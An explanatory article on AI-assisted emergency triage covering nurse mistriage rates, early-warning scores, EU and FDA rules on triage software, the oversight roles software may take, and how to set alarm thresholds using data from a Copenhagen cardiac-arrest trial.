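# AI triage under time pressure and how errors in prioritization are caught

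## What triage is, and how people get it wrong

Triage means sorting people, or sites such as collapsed buildings, by how urgently they need help when help is limited. Emergency call centres, ambulance services, hospitals and disaster teams all do it, often within minutes and with little information. Dispatchers, paramedics and nurses have long relied on fixed questions and simple scores. AI systems now take part too, in roles ranging from transcribing calls to proposing or setting a priority. People make many triage errors, so any judgement about an AI system has to start from how well people do the same work.

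### From the phone call to the hospital door

A hypothetical 68-year-old woman who has had a cough for a week wakes one morning feverish, breathless and weak. Her daughter rings the emergency number. The dispatcher cannot examine the woman, so he has to rely on what the daughter tells him about where they are, whether her mother is awake, how she is breathing and what has changed since last night. He uses the answers to give the call a priority, which determines how soon an ambulance leaves and sometimes what kind of crew it carries. If six other calls are waiting, the priority also determines which patients go before her. In some centres, a second dispatcher who has not heard the call chooses the vehicle. The ambulance crew can then measure what the dispatcher could only ask about. At the hospital, a triage nurse prioritizes her again, this time against everyone else in the waiting room.

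In the United States, that nurse almost certainly uses the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale that emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised in 1998. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports that 94% of US emergency departments use it. The nurse works through four questions in a fixed order.

1. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention right now, such as help with breathing or emergency drugs? If so, she is level 1.
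2. Is she at high risk of getting worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, she is level 2.
3. How many kinds of resource will the department need before it can admit her, transfer her or send her home? Two or more make her level 3, one makes her level 4, none makes her level 5.
4. Are her vital signs outside the safe range? For an adult that means a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or an oxygen saturation below 92%. If so, the nurse reconsiders the level.

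The third question counts kinds of resource. A blood count and a test of blood salts are one resource because both are laboratory tests, while a blood count and a chest X-ray are two. Tablets, crutches and a tetanus injection do not count. The lower three levels therefore rank stable patients by how many kinds of resource they are likely to need, which is only a loose measure of danger.

The woman with the cough is awake and talking, so she is not level 1. Suppose the nurse does not think she is high-risk either. She will need blood tests, an X-ray and probably fluids through a vein, which puts her at level 3. But her pulse is 108 and she is taking 23 breaths a minute, so at the fourth question the nurse has to reconsider whether she belongs at level 2. The algorithm does not settle this. One experienced nurse might suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and move her up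 to level 2, while another might put the fast pulse down to fever and keep her at level 3.

Colleagues also sometimes urge triage nurses to lower a patient's level because the department is full, a practice the Emergency Nurses Association calls "dangerous but not uncommon". A level is supposed to describe the patient's risk, regardless of how full the department is. The Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales set a time limit for a doctor to see patients at each level, but ESI does not.

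### A score from vital signs

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) leaves much less to judgement. It was introduced in Britain in 2012 to standardise how staff record and respond to signs that a patient is deteriorating. The Royal College of Physicians' *Executive summary* (2017) of the revised version, NEWS2, says the score is widely used across the National Health Service and in other countries. Staff take seven observations and give each one 0 to 3 points according to how far it is from normal. Under the bands in the college's *Chart 1* (2017), the same woman scores as follows.

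| Observation | Her reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 23 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 104 mmHg | 1 |
| Pulse per minute | 108 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.6 °C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **6** |

None of her readings looks dramatic alone, but together they put her at medium risk, because the college's *Chart 2* (2017) treats a total of 5 or 6 as the key threshold for an urgent response and 7 or more as high risk. For her score, *Chart 4* (2017) requires the nurse to tell the medical team immediately, ask for an urgent assessment, and repeat the observations at least every hour. If she became confused an hour later, that alone would add 3 points and take her to 9, which calls for a team with critical care skills. A score of 3 on any one observation also triggers an urgent review,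 however low the total.

NEWS is quick to calculate, and two nurses with the same readings will get the same number. But it has no entry for pain or for sudden weakness in an arm, so a patient in the first hour of a stroke can score 0.

### Two kinds of error, and how to count them

Undertriage means giving a case a lower priority than it needs, and overtriage means giving it a higher one. To measure either, someone has to decide afterwards which cases were true emergencies and compare that with the priority each case received. The counts below are invented.

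| | True emergency | Not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Lower priority | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are true emergencies, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. The 10 patients at the bottom left are undertriaged, and the 95 at the top right are overtriaged.

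The positive predictive value is only 30%, despite a specificity of 90%, because emergencies are rare. Each non-emergency has only a one-in-ten chance of a false flag, but there are 950 of them. If only 10 callers in the thousand had a true emergency, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 8 correct flags and 99 false ones. The positive predictive value would drop to about 7%, even though the system would be no worse at telling the two groups apart. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know how common emergencies were in the group used to measure it.

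Undertriage is harder to notice than overtriage. Whoever attends to an overtriaged patient soon discovers that the case could have waited, but nobody is hurrying to see an undertriaged one. In the table, the 10 missed emergencies are among 865 low-priority patients, with nothing to distinguish them. Staff will find the error only if one of them collapses in view or somebody later traces what happened to all the low-priority patients.

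Undertriage also harms the patient whose priority was wrong, while overtriage mostly harms someone else who needed the bed or the ambulance. How much harm overtriage does depends on how busy the service is. Sending an unnecessary ambulance on a quiet night wastes fuel, but if it was the last one free, another patient may die waiting. A service can't solve this simply by being cautious, because putting every patient at level 1 would eliminate undertriage but leave staff with no way to tell whom to treat first.

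### How often nurses get it wrong

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) is the largest measurement of human triage. It covers 5.3 million adult visits between 2016 and 2020 at Kaiser Permanente, a health care provider that runs 21 emergency departments in northern California. In earlier studies, experts had mostly reviewed small numbers of records or made-up cases. For this one, five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses wrote rules that a computer could apply to every record, comparing the level the nurse assigned with the care that followed. A level 3 patient who went on to need a critical intervention, such as a breathing tube, was counted as undertriaged. A level 2 or level 3 patient who used fewer than two resources was counted as overtriaged. Clinicians then reviewed 200 random records without seeing the computer's results,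 and agreed with them in 96% of cases.

By those rules, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of visits, overtriaging 28.9% and undertriaging 3.3%. Many of these errors were minor. When the researchers counted only large mismatches, overtriage fell to about 7% of visits (patients at level 2 or 3 who used no resources) and undertriage to about 1%. That 1% still amounts to some 58,000 of the 5.3 million visits, including visits by stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs but whom nurses had put at level 4.

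Sensitivity is the more useful number for comparison with an AI system. Nurses put 65.9% of the patients who needed a critical intervention at level 1 or 2, so about a third started in the middle or at the back of the queue. Specificity was 83.4%. Applied to the 963,046 visits at level 1 or 2, those two rates imply a positive predictive value of roughly 11%. This is less bad than it sounds, because level 2 is for patients who might deteriorate, and many do not. The nurses did better with the most extreme cases. Among patients who needed a lifesaving intervention within about an hour of arrival, 14.1% were at level 3 or below. A further 46.8% were at level 2 when they should have been at level 1, but this error matters less because level 2 patients are also meant to be seen quickly.

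Undertriage was three times as common in some of the 21 Kaiser departments as in others. After adjustment for vital signs, other illnesses and other factors, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of undertriage than White patients, and people taking insulin or a related class of diabetes drug had a 30% higher risk than people who did not. Nurses made more undertriage and overtriage errors outside office hours. Because departments differ so much, an AI system that beats the Kaiser average might still do worse than the nurses at a good hospital, and one that beats the nurses at a weak hospital might still perform poorly.

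These figures are limited by how the rules define need. Sax and colleagues judged each visit by the care the patient went on to receive, which the triage nurse could not know in advance. A patient who was stable on arrival and collapsed two hours later may count as undertriaged, even though nobody could have predicted the collapse. The opposite problem is probably more serious. If a nurse underrated a patient with a heart attack, and the doctor also missed it and sent the patient home after a few tests, the patient received no critical intervention and so counts as correctly triaged. The study also left out people who gave up waiting and went home. The true rate of undertriage could be higher or lower than 3.3%, and the same uncertainty makes nurses' past decisions a flawed standard for testing an AI.

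Other estimates vary widely, largely because researchers define errors differently. In the earlier work that Sax and colleagues reviewed, mistriage rates with ESI ranged from 12% to 45%. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which nurses chose the right level 59% of the time, and one in which they answered the second question, about high risk, correctly only about 43% of the time. Its 2023 handbook introduced version 5 of ESI, which simplifies that question, but the Kaiser data all come from version 4.

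### What the errors cost

*Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2026) uses the same five years of Kaiser visits to examine whether a wrong triage level changes what happens to the patient. After adjustment for other differences, high-acuity patients whom nurses had undertriaged waited 8 minutes longer for care than high-acuity patients triaged correctly. The researchers also tracked admission to intensive care and short-term death, but they conclude only that mistriage was associated with small delays.

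Eight minutes is less than one might fear, and it suggests that emergency departments have ways of catching their own errors. A nurse walks past and notices, a relative complains, or a blood result comes back. But eight minutes is an average over many conditions, and a delay of that length hardly matters for most infections but matters a lot for somebody who is bleeding heavily. The average also leaves out patients whose need staff never recognised, because the method cannot time them.

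Overtriage also delayed the overtriaged patients themselves. Low-acuity patients assigned too high a level waited 3 minutes longer for care than similar patients assigned the right level, and spent 42 minutes longer in the department. One plausible reason is that they queued for a full bed instead of going to the fast-track area that many hospitals keep for minor problems. The comparison does not measure how long they kept other people out of those beds.

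### AI in the call centre

AI is also spreading at the start of the patient's path, the emergency call, though the best recent figure is imprecise. Carey (2026) reports in *Survey*, a news report of 3 December on the ambulance-service site EMS1, that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a poll of 740 emergency communications professionals in the United States. The share with a working system must be smaller, by an unknown amount, because the figure includes centres that are still comparing products.

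A day later, SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) reported what appears to be the same survey, but used the term "exploring", which covers more centres than "evaluating". It attributes the research to APCO International, a professional association for emergency communications staff, and the company RapidSOS. RapidSOS has a stake in the results because, in *First Response, FUTURE TECH*, it markets AI to 911 centres for transcription, translation and the automation of non-emergency tasks, nearly the same uses that respondents said should come first. Respondents also broadly agreed that AI will never replace human public safety workers.

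Of those uses, handling non-emergency calls comes closest to triage, because somebody or something must first judge that a call is not an emergency. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, reported in 2025 that AI tools had cut non-emergency call volume by up to 40% at Jeffcom 911 in Colorado and by 36% on average in Monterey County, California. Those percentages measure work taken off the staff, not how many of the diverted callers needed an ambulance.

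## Choosing what the AI may decide, and what the law requires

A service that adopts AI for triage first has to choose what the software may decide. It could use the same model to review past calls or to dispatch ambulances. A mistake that wastes ten minutes of a reviewer's time could kill a patient if the software controls dispatch.

### Six roles, from reviewing to deciding

Suppose the 68-year-old woman with the cough has sepsis, but the software wrongly rates her as low-risk and nobody notices. What happens to her depends on the role the service has given the software. The roles below are ordered from least to most reliance on the software.

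1. Reviewing finished calls. The software goes through recordings and picks out calls that staff may have got wrong. If it passes over hers, her care does not change, because it has already happened. The service loses a chance to learn from the call and may believe it is safer than it is.
2. Alerting during a call. The software analyses the conversation and shows the dispatcher a warning if it detects signs of an emergency. No warning appears, so he sets the priority as he would have done without the software, unless he has come to treat the lack of a warning as reassurance.
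3. Ranking those who wait. The software orders the unanswered calls or the patients in the waiting room. She goes to the back and stays there while others pass her. Nobody has decided that she can wait, because staff simply take whoever is at the top.
4. Recommending an acuity level. The software proposes level 4 on the Emergency Severity Index, and a nurse who might have chosen level 2 accepts it. The record shows a nurse's decision, and a later reviewer may not be able to tell where the error began.
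5. Suggesting diversion to lesser care. The software suggests a nurse line or a clinic appointment instead of an ambulance, and the dispatcher agrees. Now no crew takes her pulse and no triage nurse sees her an hour later. She has lost the later checks that often catch a first mistake, and her daughter will have to realise that something is wrong and ring again.
6. Deciding alone. The software sets the priority and nobody looks at the case before it takes effect. Whatever made it underrate her will probably make it underrate similar callers too, in every centre that runs the same version. Dispatchers also make mistakes, but they don't all make the same one.

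Software can move up this scale without anyone deciding that it should. If nurses accept nearly every recommended level, the recommendation works much like a decision, regardless of how the hospital classifies it.

### Raising a priority and lowering one

It also matters a great deal whether the software can lower a priority or only raise one. In the earlier invented example of a thousand callers, staff caught 40 of the 50 emergencies and overtriaged 95 other people. Suppose software that can only raise priorities finds 5 of the 10 emergencies that staff missed. Undertriage falls from 10 to 5, and any false alarms the software adds increase the number of people overtriaged.

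Suppose the service also lets the software lower priorities. It correctly downgrades 60 of the 95 overtriaged callers, but it also downgrades 4 of the 40 emergencies that staff had got right, which raises the number of undertriaged emergencies to 9. That is still slightly better than having no software, but 4 of those 9 patients would have had their ambulance without it. Like other undertriaged patients, these 4 are hard to find.

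Services want software that can lower priorities because correct downgrades free up ambulances, whereas software that only raises priorities gives staff more urgent work. On a busy night, the ambulances freed by the 60 correct downgrades might save more than four people. So it can be right to let software lower priorities, but a service can only know this by tracing what happened to the people whose priority was lowered.

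Software that can only raise a patient's priority can still do harm. A dispatcher who relies on its warnings may listen less carefully. Moving one patient up a queue also moves others down, so ranking software lowers some patients even if its makers describe it as a tool for finding the urgent ones.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch emergency services or set their priority, or to triage emergency patients (Annex III, point 5(d)). High-risk systems are legal, but the companies that provide them and the services that use them have extra duties.

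The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, apply this to examples close to most of the six roles. Under the draft, an assistant that listens to a call and helps the call-taker judge its severity is high-risk. So is software that picks out life-threatening calls from those waiting to be answered, even though a person decides which to take. Software that prioritises patients in an emergency department and chatbots that triage people in a mental health crisis are also high-risk.

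Plain transcription falls outside point 5(d), even if the software also picks out relevant keywords. The listening assistant works from keywords too, but it is covered because it helps to classify the call. The distinction is narrow, and a product that highlighted "not breathing" in red would be hard to place.

A high-risk system stays in that class even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission reasons that the class depends on the system's purpose, which human supervision doesn't change. A narrow exemption covers systems that do only procedural or preparatory work, improve on work a person has finished, or look for unusual patterns in past decisions. Of the six roles, reviewing finished calls has the best chance of qualifying. But no system that profiles people can use the exemption, and profiling includes evaluating someone's health or performance at work. A review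 tool that scored individual dispatchers would therefore lose the exemption, and one that re-estimated how ill each caller had been might too.

These guidelines would not bind anyone even in final form. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte points out in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

The duties themselves are in the Act. Three of them matter most for triage.

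- Human oversight (Article 14). The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own evidence points against it. The hospital or dispatch centre must give this job to people with the training and authority to do it (Article 26).
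- Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26). The system must record events automatically, and whoever controls the logs must keep them for at least six months.
- Monitoring (Articles 26 and 72). The hospital or dispatch centre must watch how the system performs and suspend it if it appears dangerous. The provider must collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision, so the Act does not in itself forbid software that decides alone. EU data protection law is stricter and, with some exceptions, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means.

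The logs record what the software did, but not what happened to the patient. If the software diverts a caller who then dies at home two days later, the log will show an ordinary diversion. Somebody has to connect the death to the call, and the Act does not specify who.

None of these duties yet applies to triage systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, the date is 2 August 2028. The regulation also dropped the planned compulsory monitoring template, and the Commission must instead publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

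If a provider has put even one unit of a model on the market before the rules start, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, which will presumably cover many ambulance services and public hospitals. The exemption gives providers a reason to leave an old model unchanged when they ought to redesign it.

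It is less clear how the rules fit together for triage software that is also a medical device. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), reads the Commission's draft as applying both the medical-device route and the Annex III route into the high-risk class at once. But one sentence in the draft applies the Annex III route only where the medical-device route does not apply, which seems to mean that a system can fall under only one of them. Under the July amendments, a provider caught by both follows the medical-device assessment, but the amendments don't make clear whether that provider has to be ready in December 2027 or August 2028.

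### What the FDA exempts

In the United States, the main question is whether the software is a medical device and therefore regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them.

1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals from a test or monitor, or patterns of repeated measurements.
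2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth part. The FDA considers that a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice, and that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. Software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can escape regulation, but the FDA will regulate it if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. Alarms for sepsis or stroke are also devices, as are programs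 that indicate whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre and programs that check hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings for signs of deterioration.

By the same reasoning, software that calculated the woman's National Early Warning Score every hour and alerted a nurse would probably be a medical device, although a nurse can add up the same seven numbers on paper without clearance. Software that recommends an acuity level for a newly arrived patient would probably be one too.

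Dispatch software is harder to classify. The exemption covers advice to professionals with a licence, registration or certificate to administer health care, and not every 911 call-taker has one. A product for call-takers might therefore fail the third part of the test, but it would be a device only if it also met the legal definition of one, which depends on whether its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. Local rules can add conditions, as Seattle's surveillance ordinance does for technology that city departments want to use.

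The January 2026 guidance changed the FDA's reasoning about urgent software more than the outcome. Under the 2022 version, summarised in JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, software failed the third part of the test if it supported a time-critical decision. On 6 January 2026 the FDA moved time-critical use to the fourth part, and its objection is now that the professional can't check the software in time. The National Law Review noticed a leftover reference under the third part, which the FDA removed in a corrected version on 29 January. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA's overall approach to such software is unchanged, and that the agency still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

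The other main change relaxed the FDA's treatment of software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA used to treat such software as failing the third part of the test. It now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software where only one option is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter's *FDA cuts red tape on clinical decision support software* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define this phrase. Triage software gains little, because the change applies only to software that passes the rest of the test.

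### Software that reorders the reading queue

The FDA has a separate device class for one kind of triage, called radiological computer-aided triage and notification software. It created the class in 2018 when it authorised ContaCT, a Viz.ai program that checks brain scans for signs of a blockage in a large artery and messages a stroke specialist if it finds any. Other products in the class move suspicious scans up the radiologist's list.

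Under the definition of the class, the software may not remove a scan from the queue or mark a spot on the image for the radiologist to look at. A radiologist still reads every scan, including those the software did not flag. If the software misses a bleed, the scan waits in the queue, and the radiologist has the same chance of spotting the bleed as without the software.

This nearly writes the raise-only principle into law, but it only ensures that a scan is still read, not that it keeps its place in the queue. Suppose each scan takes five minutes to read and the software wrongly moves three scans ahead of the one that was next. That scan now waits an extra 15 minutes, and if it shows a bleed that the software missed, the patient is worse off than without the software.

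### Oversight when there are only seconds

The EU expects people to oversee triage AI, but the FDA doubts that they can check urgent advice in time, which suggests an objection to the EU's oversight duty. If a doctor with a sepsis alarm can't review the basis for it, a dispatcher with a caller on the line and ten seconds to act can hardly do better. The dispatcher would be signing off on the decision without scrutinizing it, and if the patient died, he might be blamed for an error he had no real chance of catching. The FDA's evidence for the effect of urgency is thin, since it cites only a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings, but the worry is reasonable even without it.

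A dispatcher can sometimes check a model's advice without checking the reasoning behind it. He can't inspect the model in ten seconds, but he can immediately notice that a caller is too breathless to finish a sentence while his screen shows "low priority". For this to work, he needs evidence of his own and the authority to act on it, and the software must not make disagreeing slower than agreeing.

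Much of the oversight can also happen when nobody is in a hurry. Managers choose the software's role, decide whether it may lower a priority, read its logs and switch it off if it performs badly. They can choose what happens when the dispatcher does nothing. If a downgrade takes effect only after the dispatcher confirms it, the patient keeps the higher priority if the dispatcher is distracted.

I find the reply convincing for software that advises someone who is talking to the patient.

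The reply is much weaker for software that ranks unanswered calls, because nobody has heard those callers yet and the supervisor has nothing to compare the ranking with. Protection then has to come from testing the software beforehand and tracing missed cases afterwards, or from having someone answer each call for a few seconds before the ranking takes effect.

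## Setting the threshold for an alarm

A triage model usually estimates a risk, such as a 6% chance that a caller is describing a cardiac arrest. Somebody has to choose the threshold, the estimated risk above which the dispatcher sees a warning. A lower threshold catches more emergencies but raises more false alarms. The right level depends on how bad a missed emergency is compared with a false alarm, which the model can't learn from its data.

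### The basic rule

Call the estimated risk p, the loss from a miss M and the loss from a false alarm F, with both losses measured in any shared unit. If the system stays silent, it is wrong with probability p, so the average loss is p × M. If it raises an alarm, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the average loss is (1 − p) × F. The system should raise the alarm when silence has the higher average loss.

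1. Alert when p × M > (1 − p) × F.
2. Multiply out the right-hand side: p × M > F − p × F.
3. Add p × F to both sides: p × (M + F) > F.
4. Divide by M + F: p > F / (M + F).

The alarm threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If a service judges a miss to be 28 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/29, or about 3.4%. Counting a false alarm as 1 unit of harm, a call with a 4% risk has an expected harm of 0.04 × 28 = 1.12 without an alarm and 0.96 with one, so the system should alert. At a 3% risk, the expected harm is 0.84 without an alarm and 0.97 with one, so the system should not alert.

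In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived this kind of rule for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient. They also derived a second, lower threshold, and patients who fall between the two get further testing.

The harm attributed to a miss must include only what an alarm would have prevented, because some patients do badly even when staff spot the problem at once. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a model that estimates the risk of ovarian cancer. It assigns a missed cancer a harm of 95, because 95% of these patients die or become severely ill. But so do 15% of patients whose cancer is detected, so detection prevents a harm of only 80. Unnecessary surgery is assigned a harm of 5, which makes the threshold 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

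The rule also works in reverse, so any threshold implies how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm, even if nobody had a ratio in mind. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains that a man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not at a lower risk, is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A threshold of 50% treats the two errors as equally bad.

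Developers often choose the threshold that makes the fewest errors in their data, which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. For the ovarian cancer model, that threshold was 31%, which missed 12% of cancers and flagged 15% of benign tumours. The 6% threshold missed only 2% of cancers but flagged 39% of benign tumours. Rounding a threshold also changes how the two errors are weighed. A service that raised its threshold from 3.4% to a more memorable 5% would be treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 28 times. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* describes how rounding can expose patients to extra risk.

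All this assumes that the stated risks are calibrated, meaning that about 3.4% of cases given a risk of 3.4% turn out to have the outcome. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that none of the 11 that developed a model had checked calibration.

### Why most alarms are false

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping, and the patient's best chance is often a bystander who starts chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can coach the caller through them. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a model that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and recalculated the probability of an arrest every second. Over 16 months it processed 169,049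 calls, of which 1,110 were confirmed arrests. About 57,000 more calls were not analysed because the servers lacked capacity, so the accuracy figures exclude them.

The model's sensitivity was 85.0% and its specificity was 97.4%. We can estimate the counts behind these percentages, and do the same for the dispatchers.

| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
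| Arrests recognised | 944 | 860 |
| Arrests missed | 166 | 250 |
| False alarms | 4,366 | 672 |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |

More than four in five of the model's alerts were false, because arrests were even rarer than the emergencies in the earlier invented example. Only about one call in 152 was an arrest, and for each arrest the model produced about 3.9 false alerts and 0.85 true ones. At the same sensitivity, it would have needed a specificity of about 99.4% for half of its alerts to be true. That increase of two percentage points would have removed more than three-quarters of the false alerts.

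The rebuilt counts add up to 5,310 alerts, whereas Blomberg and colleagues report 5,847. The difference may come from arrests that ambulance crews witnessed, which the accuracy figures exclude. The dispatchers saw the model's alerts on some calls, so their column does not purely measure unaided performance. In the randomized comparison, however, seeing the alerts did not significantly improve their recognition of arrests.

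A service that wants an alert at any risk above 3.4% should expect most alerts to be false, so a positive predictive value of 17.8% does not by itself mean that the threshold was too low. Dispatchers may still learn to disregard a warning that is wrong about four times out of five, and the formula does not account for this.

### The price of obeying every alert

Based on the counts in the table, the model would find about 84 more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers and raise about 3,700 more false alarms, or 44 for each extra arrest. But not every false alarm sends out another ambulance. Of the 4,283 false alerts in the randomized calls, 2,764 were for patients who got the full emergency response anyway, presumably because the caller had described something else that sounded serious.

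Blomberg and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have sent 1,519 more full responses, each with an ambulance and a vehicle carrying a physician. The number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens would have risen by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968. Dispatchers would also have recognised 54 more arrests, or one for about every 28 extra responses, the ratio used in the worked example above. At that ratio, a service should follow every alert if it considers a missed arrest 100 times as bad as an unneeded response, but not if it considers it 10 times as bad.

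The figure of 28 is rough because the two numbers behind it come from different sets of calls. The 54 arrests are those dispatchers missed among the 654 calls left after the researchers excluded calls such as repeats and those forwarded from other services. The 1,519 responses come from false alerts across all 5,242 randomized calls. Counting missed arrests across all 5,242 calls as well would probably lower the figure.

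False alarms can also cause several harms. A dispatcher who believes a false alert may tell a caller to start compressions on someone whose heart is beating. This seems fairly safe. In *Does delivering chest compressions to patients who are not in cardiac arrest*, Williamson, Heng and colleagues (2024) found five studies covering 1,031 such people, of whom fewer than 1% were injured and 2% had symptoms such as chest pain, though they rate the evidence as very low in certainty. The drive adds risk too, since ambulances crash more than twice as often with lights and sirens, according to research cited in *Prehospital Use of Lights and Sirens in Stroke*.

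Some benefits are missing too. In the half of the trial where dispatchers saw the alerts, obeying them would have sped up the recognition of 296 other arrests by about 20 seconds each. On the other hand, some of the patients in the 54 recognised arrests would have died whatever the dispatcher did. Only about 30% of the patients in the trial regained a heartbeat.

The biggest omission is the patient who needed one of those 1,519 ambulances and had to wait for another.

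### When ambulances are scarce

F, the harm from a false alarm, depends on how busy the service is, but the formula treats it as a fixed number. *Using machine learning to assess the extent of busy ambulances* covers 216,787 acute incidents in Central Norway between 2013 and 2022, and reports an average probability of 26.7% that a suitable ambulance was busy. Each 10-percentage-point rise in that probability was associated with a delay of 0.60 minutes. If the relationship is linear, patients wait about six minutes longer when their ambulance is certain to be busy than when it is certain to be free.

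A service could raise its threshold at busy times. *Facilitating Safe Discharge Through Predicting Disease Progression in Moderate Coronavirus Disease 2019* applies this approach to hospital beds. A 5% threshold, at which one necessary admission is worth 19 unnecessary ones, suits periods when beds are less scarce. The basic version of the model, which used clinical information alone, did better than admitting everyone, but only at thresholds above 15%. A service may therefore not need a model when false alarms do little enough harm.

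If three intensive care beds are free and five patients are above the threshold, the threshold can't determine who gets a bed. The patients must be ranked, and ranking them by risk alone can put them in the wrong order. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) uses a limit of three beds to show how much such a constraint can reduce the benefit of a model that looks good in theory.

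Suppose the 68-year-old woman with the cough rings at the same time as a man whose face is swelling after a wasp sting. One ambulance is free, and the next will be free in 20 minutes. The figures are invented.

| | Woman with cough | Man with sting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a true emergency | 40% | 10% |
| Added risk of death from waiting 20 minutes, if it is one | 1 percentage point | 30 percentage points |
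| Expected extra deaths per 100 such patients who wait | 0.4 | 3 |

Both are far above a 3.4% threshold, so the alarm rule would send an ambulance to each of them at once. The woman is four times as likely to have a true emergency, but the ambulance should go to the man, because making him wait does more than seven times as much expected harm. The example also gives a value for F. Sending the ambulance to the woman when she has only a bad cold causes 3 deaths per 100 such nights, but it would do almost no harm if the man had never called.

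If the jobs differ in length, the order should reflect that as well. *Scheduling with Predictions* (Cho, Henderson and Shmoys, 2022) builds on an old result in scheduling theory, that the total harm from waiting is lowest when jobs are ranked by their harm per minute of delay divided by the time they will take, and the highest is done first. The paper considers a radiologist who has only an error-prone prediction of which scans are urgent, and who learns the truth partway through reading each one. It is always worth finishing an urgent scan, but it may be worth setting aside a non-urgent one to open the next, depending on how likely the next is to be urgent and how much work is left on the current one. In this simplified setting, the best policy is again a threshold, but one that depends on the rest of the queue.

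Sending an ambulance also leaves its area uncovered for later callers. *A model for optimally dispatching ambulances to emergency calls with classification errors* (McLay and Mayorga, 2013) accounts for those callers and for the chance that the dispatcher has misjudged the present one.

False alarms can even hurt the patients the alarm is meant to help. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025), Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues at the FDA simulated one radiologist reading brain scans in a moderately busy department, with software that moved suspected artery blockages to the front of the queue. Lowering the software's threshold at first saved time for patients with a blockage. Once the software wrongly flagged more than about 20% of the blockage-free scans it checked, false alarms began to crowd the front and the saving shrank. By then,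 patients with a type of brain bleed that the software did not look for were waiting longer, and at the lowest thresholds their delay reached about 50 minutes.

One remedy is to train a model on the cost of waiting from the start. Kellogg Insight's *How a Different AI Approach Can Cut the Queue* (2026) describes a comparison of two models on 112,120 chest X-rays. One predicted the diagnosis and then looked up its priority, while the other assigned the priority directly. The direct model cut the simulated cost of waiting by more than 30%, though this result depends on urgency rankings that the researchers drew up with clinicians. In theory, the two models do equally well only if the diagnoses are always right. A Swedish trial has since tested ranking by risk on real callers waiting for ambulances.

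### Who should set the costs

Software companies usually supply a default threshold. A service that keeps it accepts the company's judgment of how bad a miss is, though the company doesn't know how many ambulances the service has. Wynants and colleagues point out that false positives do more harm when waiting lists are long, so the same model may need different thresholds in different places.

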